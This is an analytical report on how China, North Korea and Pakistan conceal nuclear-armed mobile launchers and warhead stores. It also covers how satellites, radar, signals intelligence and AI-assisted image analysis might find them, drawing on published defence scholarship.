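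An attacker who wanted to be sure of destroying every nuclear-armed DF-26 might therefore have to hunt three times as many launchers as there are nuclear warheads. The conventional launchers act as decoys, whether or not China intended them to. Nuclear units may look different from the rest, which would weaken this protection. Some analysts believe crews can swap one kind of warhead for the other even after loading the missile on its vehicle, but Kristensen and colleagues think this is limited because the nuclear mission requires special equipment and trained personnel. At least one brigade, at Korla, reportedly has both nuclear and conventional missions.

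The same confusion could provoke the attack China fears. An American commander might mistake preparations to fire a conventional DF-26 at Guam for preparations for a nuclear strike, and try to destroy the launcher first.

It isn't clear that China mixed its nuclear and conventional forces on purpose. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, cites the political scientist David Logan's finding that American analysts tend to see the mixing as intentional where their Chinese counterparts often do not. Chinese experts in Li and Zhao's volume wanted a firm barrier between nuclear weapons and conventional war, and the DF-26 makes that barrier harder to maintain. China may have mixed them more for convenience than for strategy, since one missile that serves both roles is cheaper to build and train for.

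### Would a conventional attack count?

Conventional weapons can block a tunnel entrance or wreck a launcher. Read literally, China's no-first-use pledge would bar it from responding to such an attack with nuclear weapons. But Kristensen and colleagues report that Chinese officials have said privately that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if its nuclear forces come under conventional attack.

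The main written evidence is a 2004 textbook for the missile force, *Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*. It lists conventional attacks on nuclear facilities among the situations that might justify "lowering the threshold of nuclear deterrence", but it also reaffirms no first use. Cheng interprets the passage as an attempt to allow nuclear threats without giving up the pledge. Gregory Kulacki, an American specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, suggests it may be a bluff to deter conventional attack. Wu argues that foreign readers have misunderstood the phrase. The lowest threshold in the book is a public announcement of the targets China would hit, which Wu and Kulacki both take as a sign that China is ready to retaliate. Wu also points out that the missile force carries out nuclear strategy but does not make it.

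Wu is right that a textbook does not bind China's leaders, and this one is more than twenty years old, but the question it raised remains open. Retired Major General Yao Yunzhu has written that some Chinese oppose no first use because they fear that American missile defences and conventional strikes could together neutralise China's deterrent. Pan Zhenqiang, another retired general, who defends the pledge, says those who would abandon it are a minority. Cheng concludes that China still follows the policy in its doctrine and operations, but that its leaders would probably consider dropping it if their survival were threatened.

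An American planner cannot tell from published sources whether a conventional strike on China's nuclear launchers would bring nuclear retaliation despite China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. That doubt gives the launchers some extra protection, but it also makes the pledge less reassuring.

### What has changed by 2026

China still stores most of its warheads separately, keeps its totals secret and repeats its pledge, as Wu described. Kristensen and colleagues think recent purges of senior officers, including the Rocket Force's commanders, have made the leadership even less likely to hand over warheads in normal times.

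Part of the force is nevertheless becoming quicker to use. The Pentagon reported in 2024 that some units were at heightened readiness and that brigades were holding drills in which a battalion stays ready to launch rapidly. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that about 34 warheads may have been on missiles in January 2026, but they consider the figure quite uncertain. It rests partly on what American officials have told them privately about submarine patrols. Cheng cites an estimate of 24 for 2024, but that also comes from Kristensen and Korda, so it is not an independent check. Cheng thinks China's wish to respond faster to an attack is enough to explain these changes, without any move towards striking first.

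The largest change is that China now tries to hide what is inside its silos. It has built about 350, which commercial satellites can see. The Pentagon thinks China has loaded more than 100 of them with missiles. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading, though they accept that it may have happened unobserved. In April and May 2024, they saw camouflage covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably meant to hide repairs to faulty lids.

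## How do North Korea and Pakistan hide theirs?

North Korea and Pakistan also keep nuclear missiles on trucks, but both countries are much smaller than China and each has an enemy on its border. North Korea hides its weapons from the United States and South Korea. Pakistan hides its weapons mainly from India and has also worried that the United States might try to seize them.

### What North Korea has

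Estimates of North Korea's arsenal differ by more than a factor of two. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the country had about 60 assembled warheads in January 2026, with enough fissile material for at least 90. President Trump has given a figure of 57, which *First U.S. President to Publicly Address Issue... Possibility of Including Tactical Nukes* (The Asia Business Daily, 2026) describes as in line with expert estimates. *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads* (Jung, 2025) reports a think tank's estimate of up to 150, rising to 400 by 2040.

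Uranium probably explains much of the gap. An appendix to Kristensen and Korda's chapter lists only about 40 kilograms of separated plutonium for North Korea, enough for ten warheads at the 4 kilograms each that Wu assumed for China. Most of the arsenal therefore probably relies on highly enriched uranium. An enrichment plant's output is harder for outsiders to judge than a reactor's, because a reactor gives off heat that satellites can detect. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) mentions enrichment at two sites and probable construction of another plant.

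North Korea's missiles are somewhat easier to count. *Is North Korea Pursuing a "Juche-Oriented" Nuclear Triad?* (2026), published by 38 North, an American website that specialises in North Korea, estimates that the country has at least 10 intercontinental missiles and probably a similar number of intermediate-range ones. The country also has more than 200 launchers for short- and medium-range missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. American defence intelligence counted "10 or fewer" intercontinental missiles in 2025 and thought there could be 50 by 2035.

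North Korea's ability to hit South Korea and Japan is much harder to eliminate than its ability to hit the United States, because it has many more shorter-range launchers than intercontinental ones. If each launcher's survival is again independent of the others', an attacker needs about 99 per cent reliability against each launcher for a 90 per cent chance of destroying all ten intercontinental ones. For the same chance of destroying all 200 shorter-range launchers, it needs about 99.95 per cent.

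North Korea may not be able to hit American cities with nuclear weapons. 38 North assumes that North Korea's intercontinental missiles have nuclear warheads. Kristensen and Korda find no public evidence of an operational warhead for them, but an American president could not safely conclude from this that none exists.

### Bases in dead-end valleys

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, maps North Korea's missile bases from satellite images. CSIS's *Undeclared North Korea* (2025) counts about 15 to 20 sites that the government has never declared, including operating bases, stores and maintenance facilities.

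North Korea's missile bases look unimpressive from above because they are small and have few large buildings or paved roads. Most lie in narrow, dead-end mountain valleys. According to CSIS, they almost always have underground facilities for the launchers, support vehicles, missiles and warheads. At Sangnam-ni, builders put a hardened drive-through structure in an isolated forked valley and apparently dug an underground facility farther up. CSIS says crews use two similar drive-through buildings at Yongnim to check missiles under cover.

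North Korea has refused to let inspectors see such places. In 2000 the United States sought access to missile bases, including one at Yeongjeo-dong, as part of a proposed deal to end the missile programme, but Kim Jong Il refused. Arms Control Wonk's *North Korean Missile Base at Yeongjeo-dong* used commercial satellite images to show that the base was still active. The images also showed a new base nearby, at Hoejung-ni, where North Korea had begun digging a very large underground facility in late 2017.

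Researchers using commercial images have found many of the bases, and American intelligence has presumably found more. Like China's tunnels, the bases can still shelter launchers and hide how many there are. Delaney's *North Korea hiding military bases that could launch nuclear missiles* describes the network as a way to keep long-range missiles usable after American and South Korean air strikes.

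North Korea may keep more than half of its intercontinental force at one base. Sinpung-dong, 27 kilometres from the Chinese border, probably houses six to nine intercontinental missiles and their launchers, according to AFP's *North Korea has 'undeclared' ICBM base near China border* (2025), and the United States puts the whole force at "10 or fewer". If both figures are right, an attacker who sealed the base's tunnels before the launchers left could remove most of the threat to the United States. The location may give the base some protection, since an American president would have to consider how China would react to an attack so close to its border.

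### Roads, rails, a reservoir and a silo

North Korea had a large force of road-mobile missiles before it had nuclear weapons, and its air force was obsolete, so putting the new warheads on the same kind of missile was the obvious choice. 38 North expects the launchers to be "highly survivable" once they reach hiding places in the field, noting that much stronger air forces have struggled to hunt mobile missiles elsewhere. This assumes the launchers get out before the attack.

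North Korea has also tried other ways of basing the KN-23, one of its short-range missiles. Crews fired it from a train in 2021 and 2022, probably from the bed of a lake or reservoir in 2022, and from a silo in 2023. A missile train can wait in a tunnel and pass for ordinary traffic, but it can't leave the tracks. Water hides an underwater launcher from cameras, but an attacker who learns which reservoir holds it has a fixed target. 38 North treats these as past experiments and thinks North Korea is very unlikely to rely less on road-mobile launchers.

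Submarines offer little protection for now. In 2023, North Korea launched a converted diesel submarine with tubes for about ten missiles, but it had not begun sea trials by July 2026. 38 North considers the country's submarines far too noisy to evade American and South Korean forces in wartime. Their best chance would be to stay near the North Korean coast, where the country's other forces could try to protect them. From there, the submarine-launched missiles tested so far could reach South Korea and Japan but not Guam.

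### Solid fuel and the minutes before launch

Crews usually fuel a liquid-fuelled missile shortly before launch, which requires extra trucks in the convoy and gives satellites or drones more time to spot them. A solid-fuelled missile leaves the factory with its propellant already inside, so the crew can keep it in a tunnel, drive it out, raise it and fire.

North Korea's first intercontinental missiles, tested in 2017, used liquid fuel, as did the larger Hwasong-17 that followed in 2022. It tested the solid-fuelled Hwasong-18 in 2023 and Hwasong-19 in 2024, and unveiled the Hwasong-20 in October 2025. The older missiles remain in service, so only the solid-fuelled part of the force is quicker to launch.

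Preparation times were already short before this change. In 2018 General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said North Korea could launch a ballistic missile in about twelve minutes.

### A small country under constant watch

North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, roughly an eightieth of China's area. Its mountains provide cover but also confine heavy vehicles to valley roads. The eleven-axle launcher for the Hwasong-17 can't use some farm tracks and bridges. Once a launcher has left its base, an attacker has far fewer places to search than in China.

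North Korea's adversaries can also watch from much closer than China's can. An attacker can observe China's interior bases mainly from orbit, while aircraft over South Korea can look sideways into the North, except where mountains block the view. CSIS places the Kal-gol missile base 52 kilometres from the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, and South Korean missiles could reach it within minutes. But the base's missiles probably have a range of at least 500 kilometres and Seoul is only 125 kilometres away, so a crew could fire soon after leaving its tunnel.

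In 2017 Lieber and Press used North Korea to illustrate their argument that mobility was losing its protective value. They modelled how much of the country's road network remote sensors could cover. In *Article Review 88* (2017), the political scientist Jan Ludvik called the analysis impressive but thought readers might overestimate how vulnerable mobile launchers were. Lieber and Press acknowledged in a footnote that the results did not apply directly to countries as large as Russia and China.

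Even if sensors covered a road, analysts would still have to tell a launcher from other trucks, and a weapon would have to arrive before the launcher drove away. The sensors would miss a launcher hidden in a tunnel. In Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017), Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on nuclear proliferation, questioned whether the United States could combine so much data reliably and get it to commanders in time. He also expected North Korea to develop countermeasures.

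Both sides have improved since then. South Korea received its first Global Hawk, a high-flying American surveillance drone, in 2019, and has since launched radar satellites that can see through cloud. Yang's *A Quick Look at North Korea* describes a plan for about 40 small satellites by 2030, which would cut the gap between passes over the peninsula to 30 minutes or less. Even so, Lee's *South Korea Should Build Out a Reconnaissance Satellite Ecosystem* (2025) found that Seoul still depended heavily on American surveillance for early warning.

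If a launcher is in the open for twelve minutes, as Selva's figure suggests, and satellites pass every 30 minutes, there is a 40 per cent chance that one passes while the launcher is visible. When one does, the launch is on average only six minutes away. South Korea would need drones or other sensors to fill the gaps, and would have to keep them flying in wartime.

### South Korea's Kill Chain

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it plans to attack North Korea's with conventional ones if it detects signs of an imminent launch. Its forces would strike missiles and launch facilities before North Korea could fire. The defence ministry announced this plan, called *Kill Chain*, in 2012, along with a missile defence system. After North Korea's fifth nuclear test in September 2016, the ministry added a plan to retaliate against the North's leaders and military headquarters.

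Bowers and Hiim, in *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas* (2021), examined whether South Korea could carry out Kill Chain without American help. The original plan allowed 30 minutes from detecting launch preparations to destroying the launcher, more than twice Selva's estimate of North Korean launch times. South Korean lawmakers had spoken of as many as 200 launchers and more than 1,000 missiles, most of them able to carry nuclear warheads. Since South Korea would struggle to tell which missiles were nuclear, it would probably have to attack them all. North Korea had also built thousands of hardened underground shelters.

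South Korea has many weapons for such an attack, but perhaps could not fire enough of them at once. Bowers and Hiim estimated that its F-15K aircraft could deliver 86 Taurus cruise missiles in a first strike. They also cited a press report that a planned force of more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles could in theory destroy 70 per cent of North Korea's long-range artillery and missiles within a day. If that share applied to 200 launchers, 60 would survive, and many of the others would have had hours to fire before being destroyed.

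Kill Chain could therefore reduce the damage from a North Korean attack, but South Korea couldn't count on it to prevent nuclear retaliation. American surveillance and aircraft would improve the odds of preventing it. Bowers and Hiim think South Korea wants its own capability partly because it fears that the United States might abandon it. The missiles would also shorten South Korea's path to a nuclear deterrent if it decided to build one.

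President Moon Jae-in's government dropped the name Kill Chain in 2018, while it was seeking talks with the North, but spending on the underlying weapons rose sharply. The defence plan for 2020–24 set aside $27.86 billion for the strike and missile-defence programmes, up from $7.12 billion in the plan for 2016–20. The next government brought the old name back in 2022.

Bowers and Hiim warned that the plan might make North Korea more likely to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis, before it lost them. It might also lead Kim Jong Un to give subordinates authority to launch. The threat to kill North Korea's leaders makes both dangers worse, because leaders who expect to die have little reason to hold back.

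### The nuclear law of 2022

North Korea's previous nuclear law, from 2013, allowed the use of nuclear weapons only on the supreme commander's final order, and only to repel or retaliate for an attack by a hostile nuclear power. A pre-emptive strike that killed Kim might have prevented that order.

The law that replaced it in September 2022 addresses this weakness. It keeps Kim in sole command of the nuclear forces, but if an enemy attack endangers their command system, it requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a prearranged plan. The law also permits nuclear use if North Korea judges that an attack on its leadership or nuclear command is imminent, even a non-nuclear attack of the kind South Korea has planned.

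The clause on automatic attack requires only that the command system be "in danger", and it does not specify who would decide this. "Automatically" need not mean that a machine would fire the weapons, since officers with standing orders could do it. The clause may be partly a bluff, but an attacker could not safely test whether it is.

North Korea wrote its nuclear policy into its constitution in September 2023. A report on the ruling party's 2026 congress called the country's nuclear status "irreversible and permanent".

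### Pakistan's launchers and warhead stores

Pakistan has about 170 warheads, nearly three times the usual estimate for North Korea. Kristensen and Korda count 126 land-based missile launchers and 36 Mirage aircraft for delivering them. They believe Pakistan keeps the warheads in storage facilities separate from the launchers.

This makes the warhead stores a tempting target, because an attacker that destroyed all of them could disarm Pakistan without finding any launchers. Spreading the warheads over more sites reduces that danger, but it requires more guards and transport and increases the number of places where warheads could be stolen.

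Many of Pakistan's missiles also have to operate near the enemy. About half the launchers on Kristensen and Korda's list are for missiles with a range of 450 kilometres or less. The Nasr, which Pakistan developed for use against an invading army, reaches only 70 kilometres. To be useful, its 24 launchers would have to move close to the front, where Indian drones and artillery could find them more easily than far behind it.

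Pakistan has also feared an American raid to seize its weapons, particularly after US special forces flew in undetected and killed Osama bin Laden at Abbottabad in May 2011. *The Ally From Hell*, an article published later that year by the journalists Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder, reported that Pakistan was moving nuclear components, and sometimes complete weapons, in ordinary vans without visible escorts. It also described American preparations to secure the weapons in an emergency. Pakistan rejected the report, which relied heavily on unnamed sources. If it was accurate, Pakistan was accepting a higher risk of theft to make its warheads harder for the United States to track.

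### India's interest in striking first

The political scientists Christopher Clary and Vipin Narang argued in *India's Counterforce Temptations* (2018/19) that Indian leaders were becoming more interested in a disarming strike. Pakistan threatens to use short-range nuclear weapons if India invades, which makes it hard for India to punish attacks by militants based in Pakistan. India's declared policy is to respond with massive retaliation, but if it destroyed Pakistani cities, Pakistan could destroy Indian ones with its remaining missiles. A disarming strike would seem to remove that danger by destroying the missiles before Pakistan could launch them.

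Clary and Narang pointed to Indian officials who had suggested exceptions to the country's no-first-use policy, and to India's purchases of accurate missiles, surveillance systems and missile defences beyond what it needed to retaliate against cities. They thought a successful disarming strike would be exceptionally difficult, but that India's preparations could still push Pakistan to enlarge its arsenal and ready its weapons earlier in a crisis.

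The evidence of India's intent is mixed. India wants better missiles and satellites partly because of China, and Kristensen and Korda find that its newer long-range weapons appear to focus on China. Bowers and Hiim call India's interest in counterforce "alleged". A Pakistani planner would have to prepare for what these systems could do, regardless of why India wants them.

Pakistan gained a more immediate reason to worry in May 2025, when India struck deep inside the country with conventional weapons. Some of the air and missile bases India hit probably have nuclear roles, according to Kristensen and Korda. Both governments deliberately kept the fighting conventional. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, calls the conflict a rare case of conventional fighting between nuclear powers.

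The strikes showed that nuclear weapons did not protect those bases from conventional attack, and that India could hit fixed sites deep in Pakistan. They did not show that India could find dispersed launchers or hidden warheads, which it had no need to do in a conflict that both sides were trying to limit. Pakistan still has reason to move its weapons out of known bases sooner next time, and India could mistake that for preparation to use them.

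### If hiding fails

North Korea's most valuable secret is where its launchers go after they leave their bases. It has to hide this from American and South Korean sensors that can watch from close by. Pakistan has to hide the locations of its launchers and its separate warhead stores from India. It also has to hide the stores from the United States, which might try to capture the warheads intact.

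If North Korea thought its enemies had found its launchers, it would have a strong reason to fire quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conventional Deterrence of North Korea* describes a North Korean strategy that already relies on threatening pre-emptive attacks against allied conventional forces to limit damage to the regime. North Korea keeps missiles and warheads at the same bases, and some of the missiles use solid fuel, so it could carry out such an attack more quickly.

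Pakistan would have to bring its warheads and missiles together before it could use them. Its most likely early response would be to disperse its launchers and arm some of them, so that it could still threaten to use short-range weapons against an Indian invasion. Assembling the weapons gives Pakistan's leaders more time to reconsider than North Korea's may have, but it puts warhead convoys on the roads when India would be looking hardest for them.

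## How are hidden missiles found, and what does AI add?

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect something that might be a launcher, identify it, track it until a weapon arrives, hit it, and confirm it is out of action. AI helps most with identifying and tracking, because modern sensors collect far more data than analysts can examine. It does much less to extend what the sensors can detect or to make weapons arrive sooner.

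A launcher survives if the attacker fails at any of the first four steps. An attacker that succeeds 95 per cent of the time at each step destroys about 81 per cent of launchers. To destroy 99 per cent, it would need to succeed about 99.75 per cent of the time at each. The overall rate can never be higher than the rate at the weakest step, so if weapons reach only half the launchers in time, the attacker destroys at most half, even with perfect identification.

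After a strike, the attacker uses confirmation of the damage to decide whether to fire again. This requires another look at the target, perhaps through smoke and dust. The attacker also has to tell a wrecked launcher from a wrecked decoy while the surviving crews prepare to fire.

### Cameras and radar

Satellites with optical and infrared cameras can show objects less than a metre across. They work well against silos and garrisons, which stay in the same place between passes. But Li and Wu (2024), in *U.S. strategy of damage limitation vis-à-vis China*, point out that such satellites cannot follow mobile missiles continuously. Optical cameras don't work in the dark, and neither kind works through heavy cloud.

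Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud. Radar waves are thousands of times longer than light waves, so a sharp radar picture would normally require an antenna far too big for a satellite. SAR instead records echoes from many points along the orbit and combines them as if one huge antenna had received them. It is good at showing terrain and parked vehicles. A single image shows where a launcher was when the satellite passed, but not where it went next.

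Moving-target radar, or GMTI, detects vehicles using the Doppler effect, the slight change in an echo's frequency when a vehicle drives towards or away from the radar. A computer discards echoes whose frequency has not changed, leaving only moving vehicles. The radar therefore misses a launcher that has stopped or is driving at right angles to the beam, because the launcher is getting neither nearer nor farther away.

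Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, tested an American plan for a radar system against China's DF-31 mobile missile. The radar could detect only vehicles whose speed toward or away from it was at least 2.4 km/h. If the radar were low on the horizon, it would miss a launcher driving at 20 km/h on about 8 per cent of possible headings, and one driving at 5 km/h on about a third.

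Li found that roadside obstacles were a bigger problem. If a launcher drives three metres from a row of three-storey buildings, the buildings block the radar until the satellite is 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees, the radar cannot detect the launcher either, because strong reflections from the ground directly below swamp the receiver. Li put the chance of detection beside the buildings at less than one in four. It was slightly more than one in four beside a steep hill, and almost zero on a road under trees.

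Those figures assumed 21 satellites, each passing over a given place for about 13 minutes, and a crew that knew roughly where the satellites were. With hundreds of satellites, several could image the same road at once from different sides, so a row of buildings would no longer block every view. Trees would still provide cover, because the short radar waves Li assumed do not penetrate leaves well.

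Aircraft can carry the same kind of radar. In the AFA panel *Moving Target Indications from Space* (2026), Lieutenant General Gregory Gagnon of the US Space Force said the Air Force's former fleet of 16 JSTARS radar planes could keep up two regular patrols, each covering an area about the size of West Virginia. He said such planes would not survive near China's coast at the start of a war, which is why the United States is moving the job to satellites.

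### Signals, people and networks

Mobile missile crews usually have to communicate, and *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) describes two ways to exploit this. An adversary can locate a transmitter by comparing its radio signal at several receivers, though satellites alone may only narrow the location to an area several kilometres across. The adversary can also read the messages if it can break the encryption. Vehicles in a launcher's convoy also talk to one another, and a scout car may report by radio that a road is clear. If a unit keeps reporting that it is at "Location XYZ", and satellites keep finding it at the same clearing, the next such message gives its precise position.

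A unit can avoid this by using landlines or couriers, but then orders arrive slowly, and the unit has to stay near a telephone line or meet a courier at an agreed place. Long and Green doubt that a government would accept such loose contact with its nuclear weapons.

Ground sensors can detect the vibration or noise of a heavy vehicle passing on a road. Long and Green count networked ground sensors among the three main American improvements since 1991, along with stealthy drones and better ways to locate radio signals. But someone has to plant the sensors in enemy territory, and each covers only a short stretch of road.

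Human sources can report things that no satellite can photograph, such as a tunnel's second exit or a unit's wartime dispersal plan. After the Second World War, an American project called Wringer questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union. American bomber planners used the project's detailed maps of military sites for targeting. But an agent's report usually arrives too late to help follow a missile truck, and the other side can plant false reports.

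Breaking into the defender's command network could reveal every launcher's position at once. But the policy researchers Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that this would probably require persistent access, which the defender might discover. The defender could then interpret the intrusion as the start of an attack, or leave the intruder in place and feed it false positions.

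### How far a launcher can go in fifteen minutes

A launcher moving at 40 km/h that has been out of sight for 15 minutes may be anywhere within 10 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 314 square kilometres. After an hour, the radius is 40 kilometres and the area is about 5,000 square kilometres, because the area to search grows with the square of the time.

Counting only the roads shrinks the area a good deal. Li used an average of 0.17 kilometres of standard road per square kilometre of China, which puts about 53 kilometres of road in the smaller circle and about 850 in the larger one. Li also assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher within 2.9 kilometres, so one warhead would cover nearly six kilometres of road. An attacker would need about nine warheads to cover every road in the smaller circle and about 150 for the larger one.

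The terrain can make the attacker's job even easier. If the launcher is on a single road with no junctions, after 15 minutes it must be somewhere on a 20-kilometre stretch, which four warheads would cover. A denser road network makes the job harder, and China has built many roads since Li wrote.

The fifteen minutes run from the last sighting until the warhead arrives, so they include the weapon's flight time. Li gives a flight time of 14 minutes for an American submarine-launched missile fired from 4,000 kilometres away. That leaves one minute for everything else, including recognising the launcher, deciding to fire and giving the missile its target. Long and Green report that in 1988 the US Air Force was studying ways to cut the time to retarget ten land-based missiles to just under 12 minutes. It later introduced faster equipment. In 12 minutes, a launcher moving at 40 km/h travels another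 eight kilometres.

### A hundred launchers among a million trucks

Identification is hard because other trucks far outnumber launchers. Suppose 100 launchers are driving among a million other trucks, and a detector flags 99 per cent of the launchers and only 0.1 per cent of the other trucks. It will flag about 99 launchers and 1,000 other trucks. Only about one in eleven flagged vehicles is a launcher, even though the detector classifies more than 99 per cent of all vehicles correctly.

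Now suppose a second sensor of the same quality checks every flagged vehicle, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's. About 98 launchers and only one ordinary truck stay on the list. The attacker misses one more launcher than before, but nearly every vehicle still on the list is a launcher.

Calculating with odds gives the same result. Before any sensor reports, the odds that a given truck is a launcher are about 1 to 10,000. An alarm is 990 times as likely from a launcher as from an ordinary truck (99 per cent divided by 0.1 per cent), so each independent alarm multiplies the odds by 990. After one alarm they are roughly 1 to 10, and after two they are about 98 to 1.

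Good decoys wipe out this gain. Suppose the 1,000 false alarms come from dummy launchers with the right shape, metal and engine heat to fool both sensors. The second check then removes hardly any of them. A perfect decoy is as likely as a real launcher to set off the alarm, so another alarm doesn't help tell them apart. Even 100 such decoys would leave the attacker with about 98 launchers and 98 dummies on its list. It would have to hit them all or find a sensor that the dummies don't fool.

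Sensors can also make the same error without any deception. Two radars on the same side of a road will both miss a launcher behind a building. A different kind of source, such as an intercepted radio message, may therefore help more than another radar.

The calculation covers only one look. If satellites check all the trucks every half hour and the errors fall on different trucks each time, 1,000 false alarms per look become 48,000 a day. Tracking vehicles between looks would cut that number, because the attacker would not have to re-examine trucks already ruled out. In heavy traffic, though, the software may lose a truck it has ruled out and start following a different one.

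### Where AI enters

AI can recognise vehicles faster than people can, and it can check every image. Winter-Levy said the United States probably already has more data from satellites, aircraft and intercepted signals than its analysts can digest. Developers can train software on pictures of the launchers that states parade, and they also have public estimates of the launchers' weight and speed. Winter-Levy called the search for launchers "in many ways" a proven application of AI, but gave no accuracy figures.

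Public tests of image-recognition software are much easier than the military task of finding hidden missiles. On MSTAR, a set of radar images that the American military collected in the 1990s, software has for years sorted ten types of ground vehicle with about 99 per cent accuracy. But the standard test uses vehicles in the open, imaged from nearly the same angle as in the training images. The software does not have to find a launcher under a net among thousands of other trucks. Governments keep their results on that kind of task secret.

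A launcher on parade also looks different from one covered in branches at the edge of a wood. Developers can partly make up for this difference by photographing their own camouflaged trucks or generating artificial images, but they cannot be sure that these match how an enemy crew will hide its launcher.

*Sensor fusion* combines reports from different sensors into one estimate of what is where, which can make up for some of each sensor's weaknesses. Moving-target radar may follow a heavy vehicle along a valley until the vehicle stops and disappears from the radar. The abandoned American Discoverer II radar programme of 1998–2000 would have marked such a spot as a likely hiding place. Software could then direct a SAR satellite to image the spot and check for radio messages intercepted nearby. When a vehicle it was following reached a junction, Discoverer II would have placed a possible track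 on every road out. Modern software can keep many more possible tracks and drop them as new reports rule them out.

AI can also learn a missile unit's routines. *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (Bracken, 2026) compares this to American car insurers' phone apps, which record where customers go and how they drive. Insurers can tell from these records whether a parent or a teenager is at the wheel. A missile unit may have habits too, such as sending a fuel truck ahead or visiting the same training area each spring.

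Tracking launchers is harder than this comparison suggests. Drivers agree to carry the app and use their cars most days, while a launcher may leave its garage only occasionally, and its crew tries to avoid being tracked. In a war, it may go to places it has never used in training. Long and Green, who are more confident than most analysts that mobile missiles can be found, stress that building this kind of knowledge takes long, continuous observation. AI could help analyze those years of records faster, but it cannot recover movements that no sensor recorded.

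Software can also use maps to predict where a launcher might hide. The Soviet SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons with its launcher, so it could use only certain roads and areas. An analyst or a program could rule out weak bridges, steep slopes and soft ground and concentrate on the rest. This works less well against lighter launchers. Li estimated that a loaded DF-31 launcher weighs about 56 tonnes and could travel on ordinary Chinese roads. The defender can also run a similar program on its own territory and hide its launchers in places the program ranks as unlikely.

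Software can choose where satellites look faster than people can. Gagnon said the Space Force was working on software to choose targets for its sensors automatically and to recognise them. The aim is for one satellite to take over tracking a vehicle from another without losing it. Dan Stewart, a former senior official at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs American spy satellites, told the same panel that the new systems would produce "a mountain of data", which he thought would be overwhelming without machine learning and automatic recognition.

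Speeding up image analysis can shrink the area that has to be searched. Suppose people need 30 minutes to find a launcher in an image, and a missile then takes 14 minutes to arrive. In those 44 minutes, a launcher moving at 40 km/h can travel 29 kilometres. If software finds it in one minute, the launcher can travel only 10 kilometres, and the search area is less than an eighth as large. Even faster software would hardly help, because the missile's flight takes up 14 of the remaining 15 minutes. Stewart also suggested sending troops only the useful facts from an image, such as a vehicle's position, which is quicker than sending the whole picture and may require less secrecy.

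The defender's countermeasures can be much cheaper than the sensors. Lalwani listed nets over roads, decoys, and short trips at night or under cloud. Darkness and cloud do not help against radar, but nets and decoys might if they are designed with radar in mind. Driving faster also helps, but it makes a launcher easier for moving-target radar to detect.

### What was in orbit by late 2026

The United States has been trying to put moving-target radar in space since the late 1990s. Discoverer II would have had 24 satellites at about $100 million each, but Congress ended the programme in 2000 because its costs and schedule were too uncertain. A successor called Space Radar was supposed to launch its first operational satellite in 2015. Li and Wu wrote in 2024 that the United States had still not deployed such a system.

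The US has since come closer to tracking moving ground targets from space. The NRO began launching a large fleet of small satellites in 2024 and soon had nearly 200 in orbit, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO's Proliferated Satellite Constellation Outperforming Expectations*. Their jobs include imaging and communications, and they are meant to provide a foundation for the moving-target system. The NRO's director, Christopher Scolese, said prototypes had shown they could detect and track moving targets on the ground. Defense Daily's *More Satellites Allowing NRO To Transition From Demonstrations To Operations* reported that the agency was ready to begin using this capability in regular operations.

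This is still well short of continuous tracking. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that satellites dedicated to ground targets could start launching as soon as 2028. The Space Force said satellites due to launch within the following year could "enable" the mission but were not built for it. In February 2026 Stewart said the NRO would launch a demonstration later that year, and that the agency could already extract a good deal of moving-target data from existing satellites.

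On 31 July 2026 the Space Force activated its first squadron for the mission, the 77th Surveillance Squadron. *Space Delta 7 Activates 77th Surveillance Squadron* (Ayre, 2026), the official announcement, describes a future constellation of hundreds of satellites and credits the squadron with "continuous target tracking". That wording is premature, since the new moving-target launches were still to come, according to the headline of Aviation Week's *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*. The squadron is due to have 61 posts in 2028. Even with help from other agencies, that few people, split between day and night shifts, could not examine the output of hundreds of satellites by eye, so the plan depends on automation.

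The Space Force's budget requests suggest that it may now be putting satellites that track aircraft ahead of those that track trucks. It asked for about $1 billion for ground-target satellites in fiscal 2027, and Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Congress had provided $154 million for buying them the year before, plus $35 million for advance purchases. Defense Daily's *Space Force Requests More Than $8 Billion For Space-Based AMTI* put the procurement request for aircraft-tracking satellites at more than $7 billion. SpaceX has a $4.16 billion agreement for the aircraft-tracking programme, according to Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Accelerates Fielding Space Based Airborne Target Indicator Program*.

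Commercial companies are adding radar satellites too. Finland's ICEYE and the American firms Capella Space and Umbra sell SAR images sharp enough to show individual vehicles. They have generally advertised *revisit times* (the gaps between chances to image the same place) of hours. Passes that frequent can reveal that a garrison has emptied, but a launcher moving at 40 km/h can travel 80 kilometres in a two-hour gap. The Pentagon's Space Development Agency has also begun buying data from a commercial constellation to test whether the data can help with the agency's own missions. Its acting director told the February panel that it was not buying the satellites themselves.

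A satellite in a much higher orbit can avoid these gaps by staying over the same region, but small objects are hard to make out from that distance. Chen reports in *3 satellites to track all?* that a Chinese radar satellite followed a tanker in the South China Sea from 35,800 kilometres up. The tanker was about 340 metres long and 60 metres wide. Seen from above, it covered roughly 450 times the area of a DF-31 launcher, and it was on open water with no trees or buildings around it.

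### What software cannot supply

Software cannot enable satellites to image launchers inside a mountain. It can count the vehicles entering and leaving a tunnel and estimate how many launchers are inside, but if it relies on images taken every few hours, a launcher may leave undetected between them.

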